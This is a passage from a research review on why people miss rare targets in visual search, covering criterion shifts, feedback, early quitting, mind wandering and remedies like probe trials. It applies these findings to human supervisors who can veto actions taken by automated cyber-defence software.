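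Sensitivity showed no reliable change (g = 0.13, with a confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.37). Positive values mean that people discriminate better when targets are common. This result is an average over studies, however, and Caruso and colleagues expect future experiments to find differences anywhere from −0.66 to 0.92. Some tasks may therefore involve a real loss of sensitivity when targets are rare.

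Sensitivity is also hard to measure when observers make almost no hits or false alarms. Because z has no finite value for a rate of zero, Caruso and colleagues replaced such rates with 1/(2N), a common practice, where N is the number of cases. This correction would give Supervisor A, who never vetoed anything, a d′ of about 2.2, even if A had not looked at any of the cases. Such extreme results are much rarer in experiments, but the example shows why a steady d′ at very low prevalence is weaker evidence than it looks.

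The researchers then looked for features of the experiments that went with a larger or smaller shift in criterion. Two mattered:

- The shift was larger by 0.97 standard deviations when participants learned after every trial whether they had been right, compared with no feedback. The confidence interval ran from 0.08 to 1.86, so this difference could be anything from trivial to enormous.
- The shift grew by about 0.05 standard deviations for each additional percentage point between the two prevalence levels.

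Professional expertise, the kind of image and time limits made no reliable difference. Neither did a summary of results after each block of trials, but all six estimates of that effect came from one publication, so they are weak evidence about a supervisor who gets a monthly report.

The results show signs of small-study bias. The shifts were larger in smaller, less precise experiments, which can happen when researchers or journals leave disappointing small studies unpublished. Caruso and colleagues think real differences between the experiments probably explain the pattern better. They also had to leave out more than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria, because the publications didn't report enough data. The figure of 1.80 may well be too high, but the direction of the shift seems reliable, since a great many contrary results would have to be missing to reverse it.

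The larger gap for this report is at the bottom of the range. Most of the low-prevalence conditions had targets in 2–5% of trials, and the inclusion rules excluded anything below 1%. The straight-line relation with percentage points cannot fill that gap, because moving from 1% to 0.1% is a change of only 0.9 points and the line would predict almost no further shift. But the ideal criterion for a supervisor with a d′ of 2 would rise from 2.3 to 3.5 over that interval, and players of the airport phone game missed many more items as their frequency fell from 1% to 0.1%.

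### When people see more of a rare thing

Rarity can also have the opposite effect. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers began to reduce the share of blue dots for some of the students, who came to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. The judgments of the other students, for whom the mixture stayed the same, did not change.

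Levari and his colleagues called this prevalence-induced concept change. In signal detection terms, people lower their criterion for saying yes when targets become rare, which produces more hits and more false alarms.

The effect still appeared when the researchers told participants that blue dots would definitely become less common, asked them to be consistent, or offered them money for consistency. It also appeared when the decrease was sudden. When blue dots became more common, the effect reversed and participants called fewer of the ambiguous dots blue.

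The effect also extended to more complex judgements. Participants who saw fewer threatening faces began to judge neutral faces as threatening. In the last experiment, participants acted as members of an ethics board reviewing 240 research proposals. As clearly unethical proposals became rarer, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

Vetoing a defensive action may be more like judging a proposal than finding a gun in a bag. Unlike "gun", "harmful" has no sharp boundary, and it could come to cover more when clear cases are rare. A supervisor who sees no clearly harmful actions for weeks might start stopping merely questionable ones, such as isolating a machine that is probably infected but also fairly important.

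### How feedback sets the direction

Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, asked why rarity makes people stricter in some experiments and more lenient in others. They suspected that feedback explained the difference, because most search experiments had told participants whether each answer was right, while the experiments with dots had not.

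Each participant did an online version of the dot task twice, once with feedback and once without. Half of the first 200 dots were blue, and then, without warning, only 10% of the next 400 were. The 51 participants analysed called fewer dots blue after the change when they had feedback, as in the low-prevalence effect, and more when they didn't, as in prevalence-induced concept change. A second experiment, with shapes ranging from bumpy to rounded, gave the same result for participants who did the version without feedback first. Those who did the version with feedback first kept their strict criterion when the feedback was removed and showed no concept change.

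The explanation that Lyu and colleagues offer rests on what people can keep track of. Consider an observer with a d′ of 2 and a criterion of 0. At 50% prevalence, the observer says "yes" half the time, and half of the errors are false alarms. At 10% prevalence, without any change in the observer, two things happen:

- "Yes" answers fall from 50% to 23% of all answers. An observer who notices only this may conclude that they have become too strict, and start saying "yes" more often.
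- False alarms rise from 50% to 90% of all errors, simply because there are so many more harmless cases. An observer who hears about every error may conclude that they are saying "yes" too often, and become stricter.

People without feedback can track only their own answers, so they make the first correction, while people with feedback can track their errors and make the second. Neither group needs to do this consciously.

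A shift in criterion cannot fully explain these data. It should mainly affect the ambiguous dots, but participants with feedback also failed to report some of the bluest ones. Lyu and colleagues suggest that some of these errors came from answering too fast, as people do when they stop looking early.

Studies using other tasks also support the role of feedback, though less clearly. In Papesh, Heisick and Warner (2018), *The persistent low-prevalence effect in unfamiliar face-matching*, participants decided whether two photographs showed the same person, as a passport officer does. The rarity of mismatched pairs affected their answers only if they got feedback after each pair. Participants who got feedback and rarely saw mismatches became strict about calling a pair mismatched within the first 100 of 200 pairs, and largely stayed so despite attempts to retrain them.

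*The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) compared searches for a letter T among Ls at 80% and 20% prevalence. When targets were rare, the 106 participants who received feedback missed more of them. The 98 who received no feedback did not miss more, but they made more false alarms. In the blood-cell study, removing feedback mostly eliminated the shift in threshold but did not reverse it, in both medical professionals and novices. With feedback, the professionals became stricter about saying yes when targets were rare, though less so than the novices.

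The table gives the average criterion for each group of drivers in the road experiments, and the criterion that would be ideal at 4% prevalence if misses and false alarms were equally bad.

| Feedback after each clip | Criterion at 50% | Criterion at 4% | Ideal at 4% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| "Correct" or "incorrect" | 0.24 | 0.99 | 1.26 |
| Only after a missed hazard | 0.12 | 0.52 | 1.28 |
| None | 0.33 | 0.46 | 1.44 |

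Full feedback moved the drivers' threshold for saying yes closest to the level that would be ideal if misses and false alarms were equally bad, which made them miss the most hazards. Feedback about misses alone roughly halved the shift.

In *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, Song and Benjamin Wolfe (2024) analysed the same answers with a more sensitive method. They used ratings from 48 other drivers, who had judged how dangerous each clip looked on a scale from 0 to 1. For each condition, they found the level of danger at which a driver was as likely to report a hazard as not. When hazards became rare, that level rose by 0.30 with full feedback and by 0.13 without feedback, which was still statistically significant. Caruso and colleagues cite this work as showing that the effect appeared only with feedback, which slightly oversimplifies the result.

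With full feedback, drivers missed even the most dangerous quarter of hazards at least twice as often when hazards were rare. A supervisor may therefore be less likely to stop a very harmful action when such actions are rare, even if that action is easier to recognise than a mildly harmful one.

### Knowing that targets are rare

The drivers without feedback may have stayed slightly strict because the researchers had told them to expect few hazards. People can learn about rarity from instructions or long experience as well as from feedback. The radiologists who missed more cancers in the clinic than in the laboratory got no immediate feedback there, but they knew how rare cancer is in screening.

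In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment that isolates this kind of knowledge. Students classified blood cells after the researchers told them what share were blasts. They received feedback only during practice. When told, correctly, that 10% of the cells were blasts, they missed 51% of the blasts. Miss rates were lower at higher prevalence.

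Having several people vote made misses more common. When each person misses more than half of the targets, a majority vote misses even more. If three supervisors each catch 40% of harmful actions independently, a majority vote will catch only about 35%. Adding voters averages out random slips, but it cannot correct a strict criterion they all share.

Epping and colleagues also ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs, an app whose users compete for prizes by labelling medical images. Two-thirds of the images each user saw had no known label, and 20% of these showed blasts. Users received feedback on the remaining third, which had known labels. Blasts appeared in 20% of the feedback images for some users and in 50% for others. Users in the 50% group missed fewer blasts among the unlabelled images and raised more false alarms, although blasts were equally common in both groups' unlabelled images.

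This suggests that people set their criterion by the cases on which they get feedback, even if those cases are unrepresentative. The experiment doesn't prove this, because the balanced feedback also raised the share of blasts among all images from 20% to 30%. The users' behaviour was reasonable, since only the feedback images counted towards prizes and users couldn't tell in advance which those were. A supervisor whose employer judges them by the vetoes that get reviewed has a similar incentive.

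### What a veto supervisor hears

The feedback a supervisor of automated defence gets depends on who notices the result of a decision and has a reason to complain. The supervisor isn't told after every decision whether it was correct.

| Outcome | What the supervisor probably hears |
|---|---|
| False veto | A complaint, if the intruder whom the software would have stopped goes on to do damage |
| Miss | A complaint, if the action visibly breaks something important; otherwise nothing |
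| Hit | Often nothing, because the damage never happened |
| Correct rejection | Nothing |

False vetoes are likely to be discovered, because an intruder who stays connected will leave records that investigators can trace back to the veto. The supervisor will then be asked why they overruled a system that was right.

Feedback varies more when a supervisor misses a harmful action. If the software cuts off a hospital server, staff will telephone within minutes, and one such call may influence the supervisor more than a dozen routine complaints. But nobody may notice when the software needlessly isolates a spare machine, or question a lockout that an attacker has made look justified. The supervisor then hears nothing, just as they would after allowing a correct action.

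Reviewers get little reward for correctly vetoing a harmful action. To confirm that a veto was right, someone has to investigate an action that never happened and establish that the targeted machine was healthy. Until then, no one can tell a good veto from a reckless one.

Feedback only about misses halved the drivers' shift, but a supervisor hears mostly about false vetoes. If people correct for the errors they know about, this should make supervisors more reluctant to veto. None of the experiments above gave people feedback only on false alarms, so the size of the effect is unknown. Complaints may also come hours or days after the decision, which adds to the uncertainty. Lyu and colleagues noted in 2021 that the effects of delayed and incomplete feedback still needed testing.

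Concept change could temporarily have the opposite effect. A new supervisor who gets no feedback and doesn't know how rare harmful actions are might start vetoing doubtful actions. But when harmful actions are rare, nearly all the extra vetoes are false, and false vetoes are the errors most likely to produce complaints. A supervisor will also usually know from the start that the software is nearly always right, because the vendor advertises it.

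Better reporting of misses would not by itself remove the pressure to veto less often. Supervisor B made 40 false vetoes and two misses, so even with perfect feedback B would learn of 20 false vetoes for every miss. If B responded by minimising total mistakes, B's criterion would rise from 0.9 to about 2, with d′ still at 3.5. False vetoes would fall from 40 to one, and total mistakes from 42 to seven. A manager who counted only total mistakes would see an improvement, but B would stop four of the ten harmful actions instead of eight.

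## Where the misses arise: stopping early, misjudging, hasty responses and wandering attention

A strict criterion describes a pattern of answers that can arise in several ways. A screener who misses a gun may never have looked at it, or may have seen it but mistaken it for a hairdryer. They may have recognised it just after pressing the key for "clear", or their attention may have wandered. More searching time would help a screener who never looked at the gun, but not one who mistook it for a hairdryer.

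### Stopping the search early

A person who hasn't found a target has to decide when they have looked for long enough. The quitting threshold is the point at which they give up and answer that nothing is there. A lower threshold saves time on every harmless display but leaves more items unexamined.

Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, proposed that rarity changes both the quitting threshold and the way people judge each item. In their model, a search runs as follows:

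1. The searcher selects one item in the display and examines it.
2. They judge whether that item is a target, using a criterion that applies to single items rather than to the whole display.
3. If the evidence is strong enough, they answer "present" and the search ends.
4. If it isn't, they go on to another item, unless they have reached the quitting threshold. In that case they answer "absent".

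When targets become rare, people examine fewer items before giving up, and they demand more evidence before accepting any item as a target.

Some invented figures show how these changes combine. Suppose that when targets are common, a searcher examines 95% of them before giving up and recognises 95% of those, so they miss about 10% of all targets. When targets become rare, the searcher examines only 80% and recognises 85% of those. They now miss 32% of targets, 20% because they never examined them and 12% because they examined and rejected them. Searching as thoroughly as before would alone reduce the misses to 19%, and returning to the old criterion for judging items would alone reduce them to 24%.

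Wolfe and Van Wert tested the model by varying prevalence. People's overall criterion and the time they took to answer "absent" changed with prevalence, but d′ and the time they took to report a target did not. A model in which rarity shifts only one overall criterion does not fit these results, because it would not explain why people give up on empty displays sooner when targets are rare.

Both thresholds should move the other way when targets become very common. The trade publication DOTmed described one of their experiments, in which 12 people searched mock X-rays of bags for weapons. When the share of bags containing a weapon rose from 50% to 98%, people missed fewer weapons, but their false alarm rate rose from 15% to 58%. In the model, a false alarm can only come from mistaking a harmless item for a weapon, but some of these false alarms may have been guesses. Peltier and Becker (2017),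 in *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, note that people who know targets are common may make informed guesses that one is present.

In 2007, Wolfe and several colleagues tried to keep people from ending their searches for rare targets too soon by issuing "speeding tickets" to those who answered too quickly. Peltier and Becker recount that people took longer to answer "absent" but missed just as many targets. They may have finished searching as early as before and then waited to press the key. Response time is therefore an imperfect measure of searching, and a rule that made supervisors wait 30 seconds would not guarantee 30 seconds of checking.

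### Looking at the target and rejecting it

Eye tracking helps researchers work out how a miss happened by recording where the person looked. They call the miss a selection error if the person's eyes never landed on the target, and an identification error if the person looked at the target but still answered "absent".

Peltier and Becker (2016) tracked people's eyes during searches at high, medium and low prevalence. Identification errors increased as targets became rarer, which is consistent with people applying a stricter criterion to each item. Earlier studies had given strong evidence that rarity lowers the quitting threshold, but little evidence that it changes this criterion. Peltier and Becker (2017) reported that selection errors were nevertheless the most common kind of miss.

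As prevalence fell, people also looked at harmless items more briefly and at targets for longer. Peltier and Becker explain this with a drift diffusion model, in which evidence about an item builds up until it reaches one of two limits, "target" or "not a target". If people who expect few targets need less evidence to dismiss an item and more to accept it, they will reject harmless items faster and accept real targets more slowly. The signal detection model does not represent time, so it cannot explain either change.

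Researchers can also isolate identification errors by removing the observer's choice of where to look and when to stop. In rapid serial visual presentation, items appear one after another in quick succession, so the observer cannot leave any unexamined by giving up early. Peltier and Becker found the same pattern with this method. Michael Hout and colleagues combined it with ordinary eye-tracked search in *Failures of perception in the low-prevalence effect* (2015). Dewis, Hout and colleagues reviewed this and similar work in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026). They conclude that people often never look at rare targets, and that when they do look at one, they are more likely to reject it than if it were common.

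Both kinds of miss occur in hospitals. Eye-tracking studies cited by Peltier and Becker found that in more than a third of missed cancers, the radiologist never looked at the area around the cancer. In the rest, the radiologist looked at or near the cancer but didn't report it. Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024) write in *Errors in visual search* that perhaps 70% of the lesions missed in breast screening are visible once somebody points them out.

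The line between selection and identification errors is not always clear. *Errors in visual search: How can we reduce them?* (2025) points out that a glance landing two degrees from a letter might be enough to identify it if the letter is bold but not if it is faint. Whether that glance counts as examining the target therefore depends on how visible the target is.

A target can also go unexamined when the searcher hasn't given up early. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes a further influence called guidance, in which what people have in mind to look for affects which items attract their eyes. A screener who always examines eight of the twelve objects in a bag will miss more guns if guns are no longer among the first eight to attract attention.

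### Pressing the wrong key

Someone who has answered "absent" fifty times in a row may press that key out of habit and notice the target a moment too late. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff suspected that this caused many misses. If so, people should be able to correct these misses when given the chance.

In Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), 20 young adults looked for a tool among pictures of toys, birds, clothes and other objects. The pictures did not overlap, and nobody received feedback. Half of the participants could reverse their previous answer by pressing a key during the next display. The table gives their miss rates before and after these corrections, and the miss rates of the other half.

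| Prevalence | No correction key | Correction key: before corrections | Correction key: after corrections |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

At first, participants with the key missed almost as many of the rarest targets as those without it, but they then corrected nearly two-thirds of those misses. Of all the corrections they made, 94% were of misses. Participants without the key also seem to have noticed some of their mistakes. They answered about 0.16 seconds more slowly just after missing a rare target than just before, although nobody had told them about the miss.

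Fleck and Mitroff concluded that prevalence does not affect the error rate when people can correct their answers, but ten people in each group is too few to establish this. The final miss rate still rose from 4% to 10% as targets became rarer, which could be chance or a smaller version of the same effect.

The displays were also easy and the pace was fast. Participants worked through 1,400 displays in about 80 minutes, averaging less than three seconds on each. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that haste explains misses in radiology, where readers spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan. They also thought prevalence mattered little there, citing the negative result from Gur and colleagues. But the radiologists Evans and her co-authors later tested did miss more cancers in the clinic than in the laboratory, so something other than hasty keypresses probably contributed to their misses.

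The speeding-ticket result also seemed to conflict with Fleck and Mitroff's explanation, because people who slow down should make fewer hasty mistakes. They replied that the participants may have delayed the start of their search, or keeping track of their own speed may have distracted them. The delay may also have been too short to overcome the habit of answering "absent".

In 2009, Michael Van Wert, Todd Horowitz and Wolfe let people correct their answers while searching harder displays that resembled X-rayed luggage. People still missed targets more often when they were rare. Similarly, in the road study by Kosovicheva and colleagues, drivers who could correct their answers missed only slightly fewer rare hazards than those who could not.

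People can correct a miss only if they eventually notice the target. They can easily recognise a lone hammer on a white background half a second after answering, but a screener may not recognise a knife lying edge-on under a laptop, however long they have to change their answer. Hasty responses therefore explain a good deal of the effect in fast, easy searches and much less of it when the target is hard to recognise.

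### Thinking about something else

Long runs of displays without a target are boring, boredom makes the mind wander, and a person whose mind is wandering may miss a target in plain view. Dewis and colleagues tested how much of the low-prevalence effect mind wandering could explain. They recruited people in the UK to search online for a coloured T among Ls, and analysed data from 60 of them. The target appeared in 10% of the 1,420 displays for 27 participants and in 50% for the other 33.

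After a quarter of the displays, participants reported whether they had just been thinking about the search or about something else. They received no feedback on their search answers, because someone who had just learned of a mistake might have blamed it on a wandering mind.

Participants missed more targets when they reported mind wandering, and the difference was greater when targets were rare. The researchers then compared statistical models of the misses in which prevalence affected accuracy directly, only by making people's minds wander, or not at all. For displays with targets, the best-fitting model included mind wandering but no effect of prevalence. The data favoured it by a factor of 8 to 10 over models that included both, and by more than 1,000 over models that left out mind wandering.

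Dewis and colleagues conclude that rarity makes people's minds wander, that this causes much of the rise in misses, and that rarity also has some direct effect. This is more cautious than their winning model, which, taken literally, would mean that the low-prevalence effect does not exist in the form psychologists have studied for two decades. Two of their results support this caution. A second method, which compared how well the models would predict new data, barely separated the models that included mind wandering. And when one model included both mind wandering and prevalence, prevalence still had a clear effect on accuracy.

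Mind wandering also cannot explain why people answer "absent" sooner when targets are rare, because participants whose minds were wandering took longer to answer "absent". A lower quitting threshold is the obvious alternative explanation.

The self-reports raise a harder problem. The low-prevalence group reported clearly more mind wandering than the high-prevalence group only on displays with a target. On displays without one, the estimated difference was about a quarter as large and could have been zero. But participants couldn't tell in advance which displays would contain a target, so their minds should have been wandering equally often when either kind appeared.

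People may have judged their attention partly by how the search had gone. Finding a T might lead someone to say they had been concentrating, and Fleck and Mitroff's participants evidently sensed some of their misses without feedback. The low-prevalence group found a smaller share of their targets, so they could have reported more mind wandering on displays with a target even if their minds wandered no more often. This is a conjecture, but the experiment cannot rule it out, because the researchers assigned people to a prevalence and only observed when their minds wandered.

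Other features of the design could have made mind wandering seem less or more important than it is. The questions came after one display in four and may have brought people's attention back to the task, so Dewis and colleagues expect that they underestimated the role of mind wandering. Feedback usually makes people's criteria shift further when targets are rare, so leaving it out may have reduced the criterion shift's part in the effect and made mind wandering look more important by comparison.

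A target still appeared in about one in ten displays, and a T is easy to spot even for someone who is only half attending. A supervisor who encounters one harmful action in a thousand would go much longer between targets, and would also get worse at detecting them over hours of monitoring. Mind wandering could therefore matter more in that job than in the experiment, but we can't estimate the size of its effect there from these results.

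### Chance misses and misses fixed by the target

Looking again is the natural remedy for a miss, but it works only if the person might find the target on another attempt. Li and colleagues worked out how to estimate this by showing people every display twice. Let P₁ and P₂ be the miss rates at the first and second showing, and P₁₂ the share of targets that a person misses both times. If misses are pure chance,

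P₁₂ = P₁ × P₂

If the person misses the same targets whenever they appear, P₁₂ equals the smaller of P₁ and P₂. A mixture of the two gives a value in between. The researchers also derived a formula for the share of targets that a person would miss every time, written here as u:

u = (P₁₂ − P₁ × P₂) / (1 − P₁ − P₂ + P₁₂)

Suppose a supervisor reviews the same set of actions twice, missing 30% of the harmful ones each time, with 18% missed in both reviews. If chance alone caused the misses, only 9% would escape both reviews. The formula gives a u of about 16%, so although the second review reduces the misses from 30% to 18%, further reviews by the same person cannot reduce them below about 16%.

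In Li and colleagues' first experiment, students searched for a white T among white Ls on a plain grey background. Nearly all their misses were due to chance. Simple haste was not the main cause, because the students had a second to reverse a mistaken keypress and the researchers excluded the trials on which they did so. When the letters varied in brightness and lay on a noisy background like the texture of a mammogram, people repeated a larger share of their misses.

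These repeated misses could come from the target itself or from the scene around it. To find out which, Hulleman, Sergi and Wolfe had 22 people search displays of 24 letters, some containing two Ts (*Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, 2026). When both Ts stood out, people missed a T at both showings in 4.8% of displays, about as often as chance would predict. When one T was faint, they did so in 17.8%.

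In the displays with a faint T, people missed the same T at both showings almost twice as often as chance would predict (12.8% of displays against 6.8%). They missed one T the first time and the other T the second time about as often as expected (4.9% against 4%). The faint letter was therefore the problem, not the scene, because a difficult scene would also have made people miss different Ts at the two showings more often than chance.

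Stopping early, pressing the wrong key and daydreaming should mostly cause random misses, since they depend on where a person's eyes, fingers or thoughts happen to be. A second look has a good chance of catching these missed targets. It will help much less with a target that someone has examined and rejected, because the target will look the same the next time.

Neither study tested how rarity affects this balance. Rarity could make repeated misses more common if it leads searchers to demand more evidence before accepting any item. A borderline target that used to meet their standard may then fall short every time they look at it.

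### When the display is a line of text

A supervisor with a veto might see a line such as "Isolate server FIN-02: signs of password theft, confidence 99%", with no clutter to search through. None of these experiments used anything like it, but all four kinds of miss could still occur, some more easily than others.

Misjudging is the most likely of these errors. The supervisor can read and understand the whole line and still wrongly conclude that the action is correct, because nothing in the line distinguishes a real intrusion from one staged by an attacker. The supervisor would usually repeat this miss. Rereading the line would not help, although looking at other evidence might.

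The supervisor could stop too early when checking that evidence. The logs, the list of critical machines and the colleague who runs the server are all part of the search, even though none is on the screen. Someone who has opened three logs for each of several hundred actions and found nothing wrong may start opening only one, and later none. People can also overlook part of the line itself. Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe (2022) count unnoticed typos among the errors in which people look at something and fail to see it, and a supervisor could similarly read FIN-20 as FIN-02.

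If actions scroll past in a continuous list, the searcher never has to declare a display empty, so there is no quitting threshold in the usual sense. The low-prevalence effect still occurs in moving displays like this. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* attributes it to the level of activation an item must reach before the observer responds to it. For a supervisor, this could mean that when harmful actions are rare, a line has to look more suspicious before they investigate it.

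Whether a hasty keypress can cause a miss depends on the software. If the supervisor has to click "allow" for every action, clicking can become a habit, and they may do it before thinking. Under a pure veto, allowing an action takes no click, and a supervisor who realises late that an action is harmful can still stop it while the window is open. In Microsoft's QNET timeline, they would have had to do so within 14 seconds.

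Wandering attention is a greater danger under a veto than in any of these experiments. Dewis and colleagues' participants had to answer every display before the next would appear, which kept bringing their attention back to the task, whereas a supervisor with a veto window doesn't have to respond at all.

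## What raises the detection of rare targets

In 2007 Wolfe and several colleagues published seven attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one of them helped people find more rare targets, and that it also led them to raise more false alarms. Researchers have since found other remedies, but several of these also increase false alarms.

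A supervisor of automated defence who wrongly vetoes a sound action may leave an intruder inside the network. The supervisor would therefore gain much more from a remedy that improves sensitivity, the ability to tell harmful actions from sound ones, than from one that only loosens the criterion, which makes vetoes of both more likely.

### Making people search harder

Many misses come from stopping the search too early, but two attempts to make people search longer did not reduce misses. The "speeding tickets" of 2007 slowed people down, and in 2010 Kunar, Rich and Wolfe showed people half of each display first and added the rest a second later.

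Two research teams used eye trackers to show people, while they searched, which parts of the display they had not yet looked at. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that people searched no more thoroughly than before and the low-prevalence effect stayed the same size, even though this feedback should prevent misses in which someone's eyes never land on the target.

A remedy can be useful even if it doesn't reduce the low-prevalence effect, because the effect is the difference between the miss rates for rare and common targets, and a remedy can lower both. In a 2015 study by Miyazaki, people found more targets overall when they were filmed as they searched, but the gap between rare and common targets remained.

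Pointing people to the right place can help. Li and colleagues had some success in drawing attention to faint letters that people kept missing. In *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms* (Kunar, Watson and colleagues, 2017), volunteers missed fewer rare cancers when a computer aid marked them correctly but more when it was wrong, which suggests that they relied on it too much.

### Making targets seem common

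A 2007 experiment reduced misses by making targets common for short periods, as *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes. Volunteers searched 1,000 X-ray images of luggage at 2% prevalence, without feedback. Among these, the researchers inserted ten bursts of 40 images in which half the bags contained a target, and gave feedback during the bursts. The volunteers then missed rare targets no more often than common ones. But they also raised more false alarms, and their d′ stayed about the same, so the bursts had only loosened their criterion.

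Bursts add a lot of work (here, 400 images for every 1,000), and Chen and Howe note that the effect of bursts fades within a few dozen trials. Professionals may gain more, since bursts of common targets improved sensitivity (d′) as well as loosening the criterion in the studies of cytologists and newly trained TSA officers. Chen and Howe explain that rarity had lowered d′ in those tasks, so bursts could restore some of it.

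An organisation could instead scatter single test cases, or probe trials, through the working day. Mark Becker and three colleagues tested this in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, published in January 2026. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a T among Ls at a prevalence of 10%, without feedback. In one of two blocks, the researchers added 50 displays to the 250 ordinary ones. Some students saw the added displays in a single burst, and half of the displays contained a T. Other students saw them as probe trials spread throughout the block, and every probe contained a T. After each probe, a red circle showed the student where the T was. Both methods raised the hit rate on the ordinary displays by about the same amount, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

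The second experiment tested whether probes also help people find targets that look different from the probes. 160 students searched for two rare targets at once, a T among Ls and an O among Qs. When all the probes contained the same letter, students found that letter more often in the ordinary displays but found the other no more often. When a letter appeared in only a fifth of the probes, students found it slightly more often.

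Chen and Howe describe a similar result from one of the 2007 experiments. People became better at finding a rare tool when another tool appeared often, but a water bottle in 44% of the images did not help them find a gun that appeared in 1%.

Becker and his co-authors then tracked the eyes of 32 students to find out how probes work. In blocks with probes, the students looked first at letters resembling the target that most of the probes contained. The share of targets they never looked at fell from 17.8% to 12.5%, and their hit rate rose from 68% to 76%. They did not search more thoroughly, since in displays without a target they looked at about 17 of the 24 letters with or without probes. They were also about as likely to look at a target and reject it.

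In the last experiment, probes without feedback still helped people detect targets, but only the letter that appeared in most of the probes. The researchers therefore think probes work mainly by making a particular target seem more common. They recommend giving feedback anyway, because without it people missed about 30% of the probes, and a missed probe can't make a target seem more common.

These results look like an improvement in sensitivity, since hits rose and false alarms did not. However, false alarms were too rare for the researchers to calculate d′. If the students in the eye-tracking experiment had raised false alarms in 1% of the harmless displays, for example, a looser criterion could explain their extra hits if that rate rose to just under 2%. That would be about one more false alarm per student, which is easy to overlook. The eye movements are better evidence of improved sensitivity,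 because a looser criterion would not change which letters people look at first.

Airports use a similar measure when they add fake weapons to images of real bags. Under this system, called threat image projection, screeners who report a fake learn at once that it was a test, and those whose monthly score falls too low must take remedial training. Becker and his co-authors cite research in which detection rose at airports that adopted the system, compared with airports that had not, and screeners found the work more engaging. The fake threats themselves may not have caused the improvement, because the system is also a training programme and the airports may have differed in other ways. Outside researchers cannot easily check this because the performance data are classified.

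### When fake targets backfire

Inserted targets were less effective in Chen and Howe's simulation of breast screening. In the Australian state of Victoria, two radiologists read each mammogram, and a third settles any disagreement. Chen and Howe tested whether a single reader could do better than two if the time saved was spent on fake cases. They kept the prevalence among real cases at 4% but added enough fakes, with feedback, to raise the overall prevalence to 44%. They told participants about the fakes because a clinic could not deceive its radiologists. Under both schemes, other participants reviewed some of the first readers' decisions.

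In the first experiment, the target was a letter T on a noisy background. The single readers found more of the real targets, possibly with more false alarms, and the evidence of a better d′ was weak. In the second experiment, the target was a fuzzy-edged disc meant to resemble a malignant tumour, and participants had to ignore sharp-edged discs. Hits rose again, but false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20%, and d′ did not improve. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. Each experiment had only 14 first readers, which could have been too few to detect a modest gain in sensitivity, but the rise in false alarms in the second experiment was very clear.

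The difficulty of the judgement may explain why probes did well in one laboratory and badly in the other. People can usually recognise a T when they look straight at it, so directing their eyes to it is enough. A fuzzy disc on a noisy background is harder to recognise, and people who expect many such discs will report some that aren't there. A harmful defensive action that closely resembles a correct one is more like the disc than the T.

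A supervisor would also need many probes. The 50 probes in Becker's first experiment raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. A supervisor who oversees 10,000 actions, ten of them harmful, would need about 3,300 fake harmful actions to reach 25%, and about 400 to reach even 4%. The fakes would have to resemble every important kind of harmful action, including kinds an adversary has not yet tried.

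### Giving people a reason to find them

Rewards and penalties change what each outcome is worth to the searcher, so they should shift the criterion. One earlier study found that paying people more for finding rare targets restored detection, but two others contradicted it. Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023), in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, tested rewards in a task closer to airport screening, with several targets and a time limit. People searched online for three objects, which appeared in 35%, 10% and 5% of the displays. One group earned seven points towards a lottery for finding the rarest object, two for the next rarest and one for the most common. Another group earned two points for finding any of them.

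Both groups still missed the rarest object most often. In the study's statistical model, a typical participant with equal rewards missed about 24% of the rarest objects and 8% of the most common. With unequal rewards, a typical participant missed about 20% and 10%. The gap was smaller with unequal rewards, but partly because people missed more of the common objects. The comparison was exploratory and involved two separate groups, so it is weak evidence that bonuses would help.

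Kunar and colleagues studied motives other than money. In most of their experiments, volunteers without medical training searched 500 mammograms, 20 of which contained a cancer. Since feedback shifts the criterion, the researchers first tried false feedback. They told one group that it was missing about 40% of cancers while most people missed 20%. This group missed fewer cancers than a group without feedback but raised more false alarms, and d′ did not change. Falsely telling people that they were doing well had no effect.

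The researchers then told another group that they were making too many misses and too many false alarms, hoping to reduce both. False alarms rose, and misses did not reliably fall. An employer could hardly keep using false feedback permanently, because staff who discovered the lie would stop believing accurate feedback too.

Honest appeals had mixed results. People who signed a pledge to search as well as they could missed fewer rare Ts among Ls, and their d′ improved with no reliable change in false alarms. The same pledge made no difference to people searching mammograms. But volunteers who read that finding cancers was important and that the research might help save lives missed fewer cancers than volunteers who read a neutral passage. Their false alarms did not rise detectably, though the analysis pointed to a looser criterion rather than better sensitivity.

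Each of these groups had only 20 people, and each person searched for only 20 targets, so the differences need to be replicated. The volunteers also read the passage just before a single session. Professionals already know why their work matters, and a supervisor who read such a passage on the first day might have forgotten it by the time a harmful action occurred months later.

### Asking for the most suspicious item

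Taylor, Hilchey and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, asked people to pick the item most similar to the target in every display, whether or not a target was there. People showed a strong low-prevalence effect with ordinary instructions, but the researchers could not detect one with the new instructions in any of three experiments, each with about 40 adults.

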